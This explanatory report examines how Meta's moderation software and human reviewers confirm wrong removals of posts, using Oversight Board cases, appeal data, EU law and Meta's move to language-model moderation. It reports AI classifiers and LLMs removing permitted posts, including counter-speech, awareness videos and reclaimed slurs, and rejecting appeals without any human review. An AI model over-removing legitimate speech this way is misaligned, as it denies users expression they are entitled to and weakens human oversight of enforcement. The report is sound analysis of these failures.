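# How often human moderators confirm wrong automated removals of posts

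## How a flagged post is removed, reviewed and appealed

Large social media platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so they split content moderation, the work of deciding which posts may stay up, between software and human moderators. The software searches for posts that probably break the rules, removes some automatically and passes others to a person. A user whose post is removed can usually appeal. Companies treat human judgment as the safeguard. Meta, for instance, gives people the job of "judgment and oversight of the system" (*Transforming content enforcement with AI*, 2026). How well this safeguard works depends on whether moderators overrule the software when it is wrong or confirm its mistakes.

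Most of the public evidence on how flagged posts are handled concerns Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta has described its process in some detail, and a separate body, the Oversight Board, publishes its decisions on individual Meta removals and the reasons for them. A Facebook post is therefore the easiest to follow from start to finish.

### From publication to the first decision

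When a user publishes a post, software called a classifier scores how likely it is to break a particular rule, such as the rule against hate speech. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that uses the prediction to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human review team. If the score is low enough, the system takes no action.

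Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) sets out the original rule for choosing between deletion and human review. Meta could remove a post at once if its score indicated a near-certain violation, and it queued less certain cases for human review. In late 2024, Meta still reserved human review for harder posts, those with unclear sentiment, complex language or imagery that depends on context. It claimed that its technology found and removed most violating content before anyone reported it.

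Some of the software compares posts instead of scoring them. Platforms keep matching banks, which are stores of images or videos already judged violating, and remove new uploads that match. Platforms have to decide how close a match must be, which is difficult. Meta gives the example of an image with a false headline about public health. One person takes a screenshot of it, which adds the computer's menu bar along the top. Another changes two words, which makes the headline true. The software should remove the screenshot but not the corrected version, even though the corrected version may look almost identical to the original. Software often misses this difference, which a person sees easily.

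A machine flag is a signal from software that a post may break a rule. A high score and a match are both machine flags, whether the platform then removes the post immediately or sends it to a human moderator.

The human is usually an at-scale reviewer, a moderator who decides large numbers of posts under standard instructions and normally works for a contractor. Each reviewer gets a queue of posts to judge one at a time. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, the company tries to match posts to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. Sometimes it also supplies background, for example that a word historically used as a racial slur can be self-empowering in another context. A reviewer who can't settle a post can pass it up to specialists on Meta's Global Operations or Content Policy teams. This step, called escalation review, is slower and draws on more context than an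 at-scale reviewer has.

Meta ranks posts in the review queue by severity, by how fast they are spreading and by how likely they are to break the rules. The last factor moves probable violations towards the front, so reviewers presumably spend much of the day on correct flags, which may affect how independently they judge each post. Meta also uses reviewers' decisions to train its technology. If a reviewer agrees with a wrong flag, that decision can train the software to treat the mistake as correct.

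Some of this reviewing no longer involves a person. Meta (2026) plans to rely less on outside contractors as it brings in more advanced AI. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, relayed an Axios report that the company put AI's share of its content review at 50%.

### Where to set the threshold

Software removes a post when its score is above a set level, called the removal threshold, and any threshold will produce some mistakes. Meta says that technology that is too aggressive will remove millions of posts that break no rule, and that technology that isn't aggressive enough will miss slightly altered copies of bad posts.

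To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a classifier scores each of 10,000 posts between 0 and 1, and 500 of those posts actually break the rule.

| Removal threshold | Posts removed | Of these, posts that break the rule | Of these, innocent posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 267 | 33 |
| 0.50 | 600 | 462 | 138 |

At a threshold of 0.95, the platform removes very few innocent posts, but it leaves 403 of the 500 violations online. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 nearly triples the number of violations it catches and multiplies the wrong removals by eleven. At 0.50, it catches almost all the violations but also removes 138 innocent posts. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, falls from 97% at 0.95 to 77% at 0.50. Real scores will be spread differently, but lowering the threshold can't reduce the number of correct or wrong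 removals, because a lower threshold removes every post that the higher one removed, plus some more. Some of those additional posts will usually be innocent.

If the platform removes posts automatically at 0.95 and sends everything between 0.50 and 0.95 to human reviewers, their queue holds 500 posts, of which 365 break the rule and 135 don't. A reviewer who agreed with every flag would be right 73% of the time but would remove all 135 innocent posts. With the 3 that the software wrongly removed alone, that makes 138, the same number as in the bottom row of the table. A reviewer who always agrees therefore has the same effect as an automatic threshold of 0.50 with no reviewers.

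Moving the automatic threshold also changes who makes the mistakes. If the platform lowers it to 0.80, the system removes the 30 innocent posts that score between 0.80 and 0.95 instead of sending them to reviewers. An appeal is then the first chance for a person to read them.

### The appeal, and what lies beyond it

In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist published a Facebook post that went through nearly every stage. According to the Oversight Board, Meta's automated systems flagged the post the next day. A human reviewer judged that it broke the hate speech rule and removed it the same day. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer came to the same conclusion. No user ever reported the post. Meta restored it only after the Board had picked the case, and then called the removal an "enforcement error".

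Most appeals end inside the company, but a few go on to the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that started choosing cases in December 2020. The Board decides whether Meta's decisions to remove or leave up particular content fit the company's rules, values and human rights commitments. According to the Oversight Board's *How we do our work*, users can appeal to the Board once they have exhausted Meta's appeals process, and Meta can also refer cases. Meta must carry out the Board's decisions unless doing so could break the law. The Board also makes recommendations about the rules and their enforcement, which Meta must respond to but need not adopt.

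Meta funds the Oversight Board, but the arrangement described in the Board's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the Board some independence from the company. Meta moved $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and announced another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't remove Board members, and none of them is a current or former employee. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair Paolo Carozza wrote that further money from the company would secure the Board's operations through 2028.

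To appeal to the Oversight Board, a user needs a reference number, which Meta issues only for decisions it considers eligible. The Board picks only a small number of cases, based on their complexity and global significance. It also takes cases that go beyond single posts, such as the disabling of a whole Instagram account in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026).

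Many wrong removals never get a full hearing because Meta reverses them once the Oversight Board brings the post to its attention. The Board has published summary decisions on such cases since 2023. In *Graphic Videos From Iran*, from September 2026, Meta had removed two Instagram videos showing badly injured and apparently dead people. When the Board raised them, Meta decided that both fell within its allowance for raising awareness and restored them behind a warning screen, for adults only. Summary decisions involve no public comments and set no precedent, which might tempt Meta to concede a borderline case rather than defend it. An admission of error is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that a removal was wrong.

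The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users there a right to complain about moderation decisions and obliges platforms to report the outcomes. Users can also take a dispute to an out-of-court body, an independent organisation certified under the DSA to rule on moderation disputes, such as Appeals Centre Europe (2025). The body has up to 90 days to rule in normal cases, and its rulings, unlike the Oversight Board's, don't bind the platform. Appeals Centre Europe complained in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms were unable or unwilling to hand over the content it was supposed to judge in the vast majority of disputes over account suspensions.

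The reporting duty covers far more decisions than any of these bodies could examine. Online services must publish moderation data at least once a year, and very large platforms twice. For a long time, each company used its own categories and file formats, which made the reports hard to compare. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) describes the first round of reports in a common machine-readable template, due at the end of February that year.

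### What counts as a confirmation error

A confirmation error occurs when a machine flags a post that the rules allow and a human reviewer then decides that the post breaks them. Reviewers made two such errors on the artist's 2021 post, one at first review and one on appeal. People can disagree about whether the rules allow a post, but the clearest cases are those where the platform itself later says that they do.

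A confirmation error is defined by its outcome, whatever the cause. The reviewer may have trusted the flag, or might have misread the post even without one because the language was unfamiliar or the instructions were bad. A single error isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Automated removals that a human moderator confirms were wrong are also easy to confuse with other kinds of wrong or disputed removal. Sometimes software acts alone, and its mistake may be serious even though no reviewer has confirmed it. In October 2026 Meta temporarily deactivated the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, and apologised. According to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026), Meta blamed automated systems that took down accounts with very high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The same thing can happen to a single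 post.

A reviewer can also misjudge a post that another user reported. Without a machine flag, the reviewer has nothing to confirm, and the mistake reveals little about how people respond to software. The two kinds of error are hard to tell apart at Meta, which acknowledges that its technology handles some user reports by itself. Automation also routes both reported and machine-detected posts to reviewers, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. A wrong removal is therefore a clear confirmation error only where Meta or the Board has said that software flagged the post before a person judged it.

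Some disputes are about the rule itself. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists a case about videos of teachers hitting children, in which the Board recommended a new exception to Meta's rule on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity. The exception would allow footage of non-sexual abuse in educational settings in certain circumstances. A reviewer who removes such a video before the exception exists may have followed the instructions perfectly, and someone who thinks the video should stay up is disagreeing with the rule.

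### The evidence available

Evidence about confirmation errors comes from case decisions, appeal statistics and outside re-examination. Case decisions, mostly the Oversight Board's, can show how one or more reviewers failed to catch a particular wrong removal, but the Board chooses its cases too selectively for them to show how often this happens. Appeal statistics usually give an appeal reversal rate, which is the share of decided appeals in which the platform changes its first decision. They can't show how often the platform should have changed it. Outside re-examination, in which an organisation such as Appeals Centre Europe judges a removal afresh, can show how often an independent body disagrees with the platform, but only in disputes that users bring.

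## Checking whether a person reviewed the removal at all

Platforms sometimes use software to reject a user's appeal against an automatic removal, without any person looking at the post. No moderator made a confirmation error in such a case, so it is evidence about the software and not about the people who are supposed to check it.

Four questions sort the cases:

- Who or what flagged the post? It could be a classifier, a match with a banked image or another user. Behind a match there is usually an older human decision to bank the image, and that decision may have been wrong.
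- Who removed the post? Software may have acted alone, or a reviewer may have agreed with a flag first.
- Who decided the appeal? It could be a reviewer or another piece of software. The platform may also have closed the appeal without deciding anything.
- What could the reviewer see? Someone who sees an image without its caption can't judge the caption, and someone who sees the software's verdict may lean on it.

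The Oversight Board answered all but the last question for the artist's 2021 post. Other case files are missing more of these answers or show that no person was involved.

### Removals without a human decision

In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video of injured and lifeless people, including children, after a strike on or near al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. The caption condemned the attack. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, Meta's automated systems removed the video under the rule on violent and graphic content. The user appealed, and Meta's systems rejected the appeal because its classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rule. In announcing its decision, the Board confirmed that the removal and the rejection were both based on a classifier score, "without any human review".

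The appeal had little chance of correcting the mistake, because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the removal. The software had flagged the video with high confidence. When Meta looked again after the Board selected the case, it called the video borderline and couldn't tell whether it showed visible internal organs, which the rule prohibited. Meta also concluded that even if the video did show them, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen, because the user was raising awareness.

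A human reviewer might have made the same mistake. The Oversight Board pointed out that Meta tells reviewers to follow the letter of its prohibitions, and that this prohibition did not let them add a warning screen to a video that raised awareness. But nobody tested whether a reviewer would have removed the video. The Board couldn't even establish whether the classifiers were able to send such a video to a person.

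After the Hamas attacks of 7 October, Meta had also lowered the threshold at which its software removed graphic and violent content from Israel and Gaza, and by 11 December it had not restored the old level. Meta wanted to catch violations it might otherwise miss, including where it had too few people to review posts. The lower threshold therefore caused more wrong removals while reviewers were scarce. The Board thought this may have contributed to the al-Shifa error. But if the video's score was as high as Meta indicated, the software might have removed it at the old threshold too.

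The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes* more firmly attributes the al-Shifa removal to the lower thresholds, along with the removal of a Facebook video that appeared to show a Hamas terrorist kidnapping a woman on 7 October. The Board considered the second video in a companion case, *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*. It used the phrase "without any human review" only about the al-Shifa video, so the phrase doesn't show whether a person reviewed the hostage video. According to an article on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta had long banned footage of terrorist attacks, and after 7 October it temporarily banned videos in which viewers could identify hostages. A moderator who removed the video would have been following these rules, so even proof of human review wouldn't clearly show that a moderator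 had wrongly confirmed the removal.

An earlier case does not settle whether a person reviewed the appeal. In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted an image on Instagram for a breast cancer awareness campaign. The image had a Portuguese title explaining its purpose and eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post, according to the Oversight Board's January 2021 decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. The rules expressly allowed nipples in breast cancer awareness posts, but the software failed to recognise the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" in the image.

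The user appealed without success. The Board established that software alone had detected and removed the post, but not whether a person ever read the appeal, writing only that the removal had happened "potentially without human review or appeal". Facebook, as Meta was then called, argued that the method was irrelevant and asked the Board to focus on the outcome. Either way, the user got the post back in December, after the October campaign had ended. But the method matters for judging human review, because a person who read the appeal and rejected it would have missed a written exception that fitted the post exactly. If nobody read it, the case contains no evidence about reviewers.

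In July 2021, Meta improved how Instagram's software detects text about breast cancer, according to the company's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. Over 30 days in February and March 2023, the change helped send to human reviewers 2,500 more posts that the software would previously have removed. Without the change, a reviewer could not have confirmed or corrected the software's first judgment on those posts.

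The Board had also asked Facebook to tell users when it enforced a rule automatically. In a text in the CYRILLA database of digital rights law, the Board notes that by the end of 2022 Meta reported that it was telling Facebook users worldwide whether automation or human review had led to a removal. Meta supplied no evidence of this. Even if the messages were accurate, users would learn only who or what removed a post, not who or what decided the appeal.

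### Appeals and reports that nobody decided

Facebook had fewer reviewers available during the pandemic. In the breast cancer decision, the Oversight Board noted that, as a result, Facebook couldn't always offer users an appeal and had said that not every appeal would receive human review.

Some reviews were missing because of a deliberate policy. The Board's *Holocaust Denial* decision of January 2024 describes rules that Meta introduced in 2020 to reduce the number of reports reaching reviewers. Under these rules, software automatically closed certain review jobs and kept potentially high-risk ones open. The case concerned a post that Meta had left up. The software closed some of the users' reports about it, and also closed an appeal in May 2023, more than three years after the pandemic began.

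Automatic closure removes the job from the queue and leaves the earlier decision in place. If that decision was a removal, the post stays offline, just as it would if a reviewer had read the appeal and rejected it, so the user can't tell from the result which happened. An unsuccessful appeal to Meta from those years is therefore weak evidence that a person confirmed the removal, unless the company or the Board has said that a person decided the appeal.

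### When reviewers overrule the software and it carries on

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) decision concerns a human error that software then repeated. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest, with three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta's software removed the post sixteen months later, by which time it had been seen three times and nobody had reported it. The cartoon matched an image in a matching bank for criminal organisations, and Meta later admitted that a human reviewer had put it there by mistake.

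At-scale reviewers identify images for these banks, and Meta guards against such mistakes by requiring two of them to agree before an image is added. If the safeguard worked as Meta described it, two people misjudged the cartoon. The software then applied this stored human decision to identical copies, removing them without anyone judging them again.

Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 times, a success rate of 98%. Meta told the Board that reviewers in those cases had found that the cartoon was allowed. This is encouraging because the reviewers didn't simply defer to the bank, even though Meta says its banks can give reviewers guidance on banked content. But the 98% rate can't be assumed to hold elsewhere, because all 215 appeals concerned the same picture, and a mistake that was obvious to one reviewer was probably obvious to the others.

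When reviewers granted an appeal, that restored one copy of the image, but the image stayed in the bank and the software could go on removing other copies. Meta had an alert for banked images with many successful appeals, and it went off around the time the software removed this user's cartoon. The alert reached an engineering team, but nobody had taken the image out of the bank when the Board brought up the case a month later. The Board couldn't find out whether the engineers had told the people responsible for checking the image.

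Meta reversed all the remaining removals only then, including those that users had never appealed. It told the Board the total but barred the Board from publishing it, saying the number didn't accurately reflect the quality of the system. The Board recommended that Meta immediately review a banked image when appeals against removals of posts that match it often succeed.

The user who brought the case was one of the few who lost their appeals. Meta kept the cartoon down, but under its rule on violence and incitement instead of the one on dangerous organisations. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes this as a "second review" after which "we upheld the decision". That wording doesn't show whether a person was involved. If one was, the reviewer replaced the software's reason for the removal with another wrong one, rather than simply deferring to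 the software.

### Meta's move to language models

In the cases so far, the alternative to a human reviewer was a classifier or a matching bank. Meta is now also giving reviewers' work to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These models can read a post together with written rules. In May 2025, the US public radio station WYSU (2025) reported Meta's claim that they were starting to outperform people in selected policy areas.

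Meta announced a much wider change on 19 March 2026. It said it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years, wherever the new systems consistently did better than its current methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified these systems as tools built on large language models. In a companion page on its rules for the change, Meta promised "AI-first enforcement" only after a system had done better in every test, including comparisons with Meta's most experienced reviewers. It also promised that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but made no such promise about appeals over single posts, the kind relevant to confirmation errors.

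In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta. heise's summary of the story, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), adds that Meta wanted AI to handle nine out of ten tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates that replacement to 2025. Neither summary separates first reviews from appeals, so it isn't possible to work out what share of rejected appeals a person now decides.

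Employees told the Financial Times that the models had blocked or hidden harmless posts and that Meta lacked adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejected the criticism. On 25 November, the Guardian published further accounts from anonymous staff, who said that the AI had trouble with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some teams had shrunk to half their former size. One employee said that even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach anybody who could fix a mistake.

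Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10% more real violations. It had given the Financial Times the same two figures in June, so either the latest tests produced identical results or they were not new. Neither figure appears in Meta's two March publications, which report narrower results, such as a drop of more than 60% in mistakes on adult sexual solicitation.

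There is no known independent check of the 13% and 10% figures. Infobae found no description of how Meta ran the tests, which languages they covered or what counted as a mistake (*Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error*, 2026). At the outset, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, had welcomed the possible benefits in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, but they urged Meta to publish its test results and offered to assess the systems independently.

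Outside monitoring doesn't show whether a person reviewed a removal, either. Infobae also relays figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks digital censorship, which recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. These counts cover only the incidents the group could document, and they may include correct removals and decisions that didn't involve AI. Across all platforms, users reported appealing in 296 cases. The group could document a response in only 98 of them, and it didn't know whether a person had written any of those responses.

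### Fewer mistakes, but possibly more wrong removals

Even if Meta's figures are accurate, they don't show that the new systems are better at catching wrong flags. Meta may count both missed violations and wrong removals as mistakes, in which case the total can fall while wrong removals rise.

For example, suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes on the invented queue from the first section, which has 365 violations and 135 innocent posts. Suppose also that a language model makes 13% fewer mistakes and finds 10% more violations.

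| | Human reviewers | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations found, out of 365 | 305 | 336 |
| Violations missed | 60 | 29 |
| Innocent posts removed, out of 135 | 40 | 58 |
| All mistakes | 100 | 87 |

The model fits both of Meta's claims but removes 45% more innocent posts than the people do. Other splits would favour the model, and Meta may have counted only wrong removals, which would make its 13% better for users. People outside the company can't tell without Meta's definition.

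Averages can also mislead because a reviewer who checks automated removals sees only posts that software has already flagged, and the wrongly flagged ones are disproportionately posts that are hard for software to judge. A model could do very well on ordinary posts and still fail on these.

A language model that checks another system's flag may repeat that system's error because both lack the same information, such as what a community means by a particular word, or because both learned from the same human decisions. According to heise, the models Meta used were trained partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, which would include any wrong removals that reviewers confirmed.

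Using a model from another company to check the first might not help much. heise also reports that Meta had used Google's Gemini and then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that some were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The study looked at what models write, not how accurately they moderate, but it shows that models from different companies can share a bias, which would make one a poor check on the other.

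The Decoder notes that older classifiers struggle with satire and changing language, which language models are supposed to handle better. A language model might well have read the Portuguese title on the breast cancer image and recognised the exception. It may be less likely to catch a mistake when another language model flagged the post, or when the caption and image lack the context that makes the post acceptable. Two people can also make the same mistake, as the reviewers of the artist's post did. But a platform that replaces its reviewers with a model loses the chance that a person will notice something the software can't detect.

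### What European law requires

In the EU, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act limits how far platforms can automate appeals. Users have at least six months to complain, for free, about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. The platform must handle the complaint diligently and not arbitrarily, reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and explain the outcome.

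The article also requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, and bars platforms from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Rejecting an appeal on a classifier score alone, as software did in the al-Shifa case, wouldn't meet this standard. Software may still carry out the original removal by itself, but Article 17 requires the platform to tell the user whether it used automation to find the post or to decide on it.

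Article 20 is less clear about how much a person must do. It requires supervision but doesn't expressly require anyone to read each post. A platform might argue that it complies if staff approve a language model's recommendations within seconds, or if they monitor the model's decisions and step in when something looks wrong. A stricter reading would require real human judgment on every complaint. Until regulators or courts settle the question, a rejected complaint in a platform's published EU statistics is better evidence of human involvement than a rejected appeal elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that a person examined the post.

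## Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs that moderators judged hateful

The Oversight Board has established that, for a handful of wrong removals, people made every decision to take the post down and keep it down. Several of these posts were counter-speech, which quotes or refers to hateful language to condemn or resist it. Counter-speech is hard for classifiers to identify because it uses the same words as the hatred it opposes, but a person who reads the whole post should usually notice the difference.

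When two moderators in a row mistake counter-speech or a reclaimed slur for hate speech, they may have trusted the machine flag. They may also have seen too little of the post, or followed a rule that gives the wrong answer even when applied correctly.

### The wampum belt

In 2021, two reviewers misjudged an Indigenous artist's post, which showed a picture of a wampum belt, a North American art form in which woven shells record stories and agreements. The belt, titled "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", told the story of Kamloops in British Columbia, where a First Nation had announced that May that there were unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children. The Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision attributes the title phrase to Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the first federal Indian boarding school in the United States. The artist explained the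 images on the belt, apologised for any pain they might cause survivors, and wrote that their "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

Two classifiers picked out the post. One analysed its content and was "not very confident" that it was hate speech. The other used contextual signals to predict that many people might see it. Hate speech can do more harm when it spreads widely, so Meta's system sent the post to a human reviewer to decide whether it was hate speech.

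Both reviewers worked in the Asia-Pacific region, and the post had more than 4,000 views by the time the first one removed it. The second reviewer, who handled the appeal, didn't know about the earlier decision. Meta didn't tell reviewers that a user had contested a decision, or what that decision was, because it thought the information would bias them. The second reviewer therefore can't have been deferring to the first, although both may have been deferring to the software.

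Meta couldn't tell the Oversight Board why the error occurred twice, since moderators don't record their reasons. Meta said that a reviewer didn't need to know the phrase's history, because the artist's own text made the purpose clear. This implies that the reviewers could read the text, so being unable to see the post probably doesn't explain the error. The Board added that the quotation marks around the title should have made a reviewer look more closely.

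Meta's guidance may have contributed to the mistake. The published rule allowed users to quote hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness, but internally, Meta told moderators to lean towards removal if the user's intent was unclear. It also warned them that even a clear statement of intent wouldn't always be enough to keep a post up. A cautious reviewer might have removed the post because of the phrase "Kill the Indian" alone. But the instructions didn't require removal, because the artist's intent was about as clear as it could be.

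Another possibility is that both reviewers knew too little about the oppression of Indigenous people in North America. Meta couldn't say whether moderators outside a post's region of origin judge hate speech less accurately. Deference to the software is probably more plausible in this case than in the others considered here, but nothing in the case shows that it happened.

Meta restored the post on 27 August, about three weeks after the artist published it. It didn't notify the artist until 30 September, two days after the Board asked to see the notification.

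### One image out of eight

In January 2025, an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem in Spanish, split across eight images in a single post. The poem criticised President Javier Milei's government and people's indifference to its policies, and it urged readers to join a protest. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* decision explains that the second image contained two slurs, "puto" for gay men and "trava" for trans women. The author suggested that readers might feel unaffected because they were not gay, trans, a woman, a retiree or a student. LGBTQIA+ people in Argentina have reclaimed both words.

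Nobody reported the poem, but Meta's software flagged the second image a day later and sent it to a moderator, who could see only that image, not the other seven. The moderator decided it broke the rule on hateful conduct. Meta removed the image, left the rest of the poem online and gave the user's account a strike, which can lead to penalties as more accumulate. The user appealed the same day, and a second reviewer upheld the removal. The Board doesn't specify what this reviewer saw when it describes the appeal, but in its analysis it treats both reviewers as having seen only the flagged image.

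The fourth image also contained one of the slurs. The software didn't flag it, so no moderator reviewed it, and it stayed up.

After the Board selected the case, Meta's policy experts looked at all eight images and concluded that the user was using the slurs to condemn the government. Meta restored the second image and removed the strike no later than 17 June 2025, when its *Poem About Political Protests in Argentina* (2025) announced the case, so the correction took up to about five months. The protest took place shortly after the user posted the poem.

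The machine flag brought the poem to a moderator's attention and also determined which eighth of it the moderator could read. A moderator who gave the flag no weight would still have seen two slurs and almost no context. The Oversight Board considered it "virtually impossible" to reach the right decision from that excerpt. The two confirmations are therefore very weak evidence of whether the reviewers deferred to the flag.

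At-scale reviewers didn't see all eight images, and Meta had also told them not to infer a user's intent unless it was clear on the face of the content. The poem expressed its intent through irony and political references. The Board judged that either obstacle alone would have led to the wrong decision, and that here they "compounded each other". The policy experts who corrected the mistake saw more of the poem and had more freedom to interpret it, so their reversal doesn't prove that an ordinary reviewer would have decided correctly with all eight images. To find out, Meta would have to show whole carousels to at-scale reviewers without changing their instructions.

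The Board recommended that Meta let moderators see everything in a carousel before they decide, even if the software sends only one image for review. It had found the same problem in an earlier case about photographs of partially nude Indigenous women, and Instagram had offered carousels for more than eight years.

Meta responded that it would assess whether this was feasible. It argued that reviewers can judge many carousel images without seeing the rest, and that showing them more would lengthen reviews and could cause backlogs. One alternative was to give the full view only to teams that specialise in context. But that would help a poem like this one only if Meta's systems sent it to such a team. Before the Board intervened, they had sent this poem to at-scale reviewers both times. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it was still in the "early stages" of the assessment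 and was working out how many posts a change would affect.

People outside Meta can't make that estimate. The company answered the Board's questions about when reviewers can see a full carousel, but refused to let the Board publish the answers.

### Two reviewers and seven decisions

A Swedish Instagram post about domestic violence, one of two posts in the Oversight Board's *Violence against women* (2023) decision, received the most confirmations. In a video, a woman described her experience of a violent relationship. The caption gave a helpline number and information about support organisations, and said that "men murder, rape and abuse women mentally and physically – all the time, every day".

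A classifier flagged the post the day it went up. A bug created two review jobs instead of one, so two reviewers each judged the post twice, and all four times they decided it was hate speech. The user appealed, and one of the same reviewers rejected the appeal. About an hour after the post went up, Meta's system sent it to a channel designed to find wrongly removed content. The same two reviewers confirmed the removal there, bringing the total to seven decisions.

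These seven decisions provide little more evidence than two independent ones would, because a person who has just judged a post will probably judge it the same way again. For the same reason, a channel for catching moderators' mistakes can't catch many if it relies on the moderators who made them.

Meta's instructions are a better explanation for the error than deference. Its hate speech rule covered attacks on men as well as women, and banned "unqualified" statements that attribute a behaviour such as violent crime to all or most members of a group. It allowed "qualified" statements, which use statistics, refer to individuals or describe direct experience. Meta's experts eventually decided that the caption was qualified because of the helpline, the woman's testimony and a mention of the International Day for the Elimination of Violence against Women.

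The reviewers' guidance listed none of these cues. Reviewers were supposed to remove a statement of this kind if the user hadn't made clear whether it was qualified. When the Oversight Board asked which guidance would have led a reviewer to the right answer, Meta cited confidential instructions about elements irrelevant to the post. The Board concluded that moderators would find it "almost impossible" to reach the correct outcome. If so, two independent reviewers would probably have made the same mistake.

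Some Board members thought that the post broke the rule. Meta's admission still makes this a confirmation error, but a less clear one than the wampum belt case.

The second post, from the same user, is a useful comparison because Meta removed it after a different kind of flag, reports from users. In the video, a woman called herself a man-hater but said that she didn't hate all men. A human reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. When the Board took up the case, Meta maintained in its *Second Bundled Case About Violence Against Women* (2023) that the video fell outside the company's allowances for sharing experiences and calling out intolerance. A majority of the Board disagreed and ordered Meta to restore the post.

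This was not a confirmation error, since Meta never conceded a mistake and nothing in the decision shows that software flagged the post. But it suggests that Meta's rules could lead people to remove posts condemning violence against women even when no classifier was involved. The comparison is imperfect because user reports can also make a reviewer suspicious, and "man-hater" is closer to the language the rules prohibited than anything in the first post.

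The Board recommended that Meta study how it assigns second reviews and send them to different people. Meta replied in *First Bundled Case About Violence Against Women* (2023) that appeals already go to a different reviewer by default, except when capacity is too limited. This exception presumably matters most in languages for which Meta has few reviewers. Meta then marked the recommendation as complete, although the Board had asked for a decision informed by research on accuracy and Meta's reply included no accuracy figures. Meta also said it was exploring ways to clarify the difference between qualified and unqualified statements in the guidance.

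### The reviewer who disagreed

In March 2023, three users in the United States used the word "kill" in posts about abortion. One opposed abortion and portrayed the other side as wanting to spare children from poverty, hunger and being unwanted: "So we'll just kill you instead." The other two mocked a South Carolina bill that would have made people who have abortions eligible for the death penalty. One of them described its sponsors as "so pro-life we'll kill you dead if you get an abortion".

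Reviewers judged these posts under Meta's rule on violence and incitement instead of its hate speech rule, but they made a similar mistake. They treated words that the users had attributed to their opponents as the users' own threats.

According to the Oversight Board's *United States posts discussing abortion* (2023) decision, a classifier for hostile speech flagged all three posts in the case without high confidence. Each time, a reviewer judged the post to be a death threat, Meta removed it, and the user appealed. For two of the posts, a second reviewer confirmed the removal. The third post asked whether some lawmakers' position was that "it's wrong to kill so we are going to kill you", and its second reviewer decided that it broke no rule. But Meta generally requires two reviews to overturn a removal, so the post went to a third reviewer, who judged it to be a death threat, and it stayed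 down.

The overruled moderator is the only one known to have judged any of these wrongly flagged posts correctly. That decision shows that a reviewer could reach the right answer under Meta's instructions. The Board also found the rule clear, so a bad rule is less likely to explain the errors here than it is for the Swedish post. The other six reviewers may have read carelessly, misunderstood American political sarcasm or trusted the flag. None of the seven was in the United States. Four worked in the Asia-Pacific region and three in Central and South Asia. Meta also had no specific guidance for them on abortion posts.

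Meta investigated each removal and attributed it to "human review error", meaning that a reviewer made the wrong decision "despite correct protocols in place". Meta had no record of the reviewers' reasons, so it could not establish why they made these errors.

The protocols made the error harder to correct by requiring two reviewers to agree before a post was restored. Suppose each reviewer on appeal has a 50% chance of recognising a wrong removal. Half of these appeals would succeed if one reviewer's opinion were enough, but only a quarter would if two had to agree independently. At a 20% chance each, the success rate would fall from 20% to 4%. The requirement prevents one careless reviewer from restoring a real threat, but it also means that a user can lose an appeal even when a moderator agrees with them.

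The three posts were back online by June 2023, when two US civil liberties groups described their restoration in a comment on the cases (CDT and ACLU, 2023). As with the other posts, Meta reversed the removals only because the Board had selected the cases.

### How much the agreement proves

| Post | First flag | Human decisions | What reviewers could see | Time to correction | Who corrected it |
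| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
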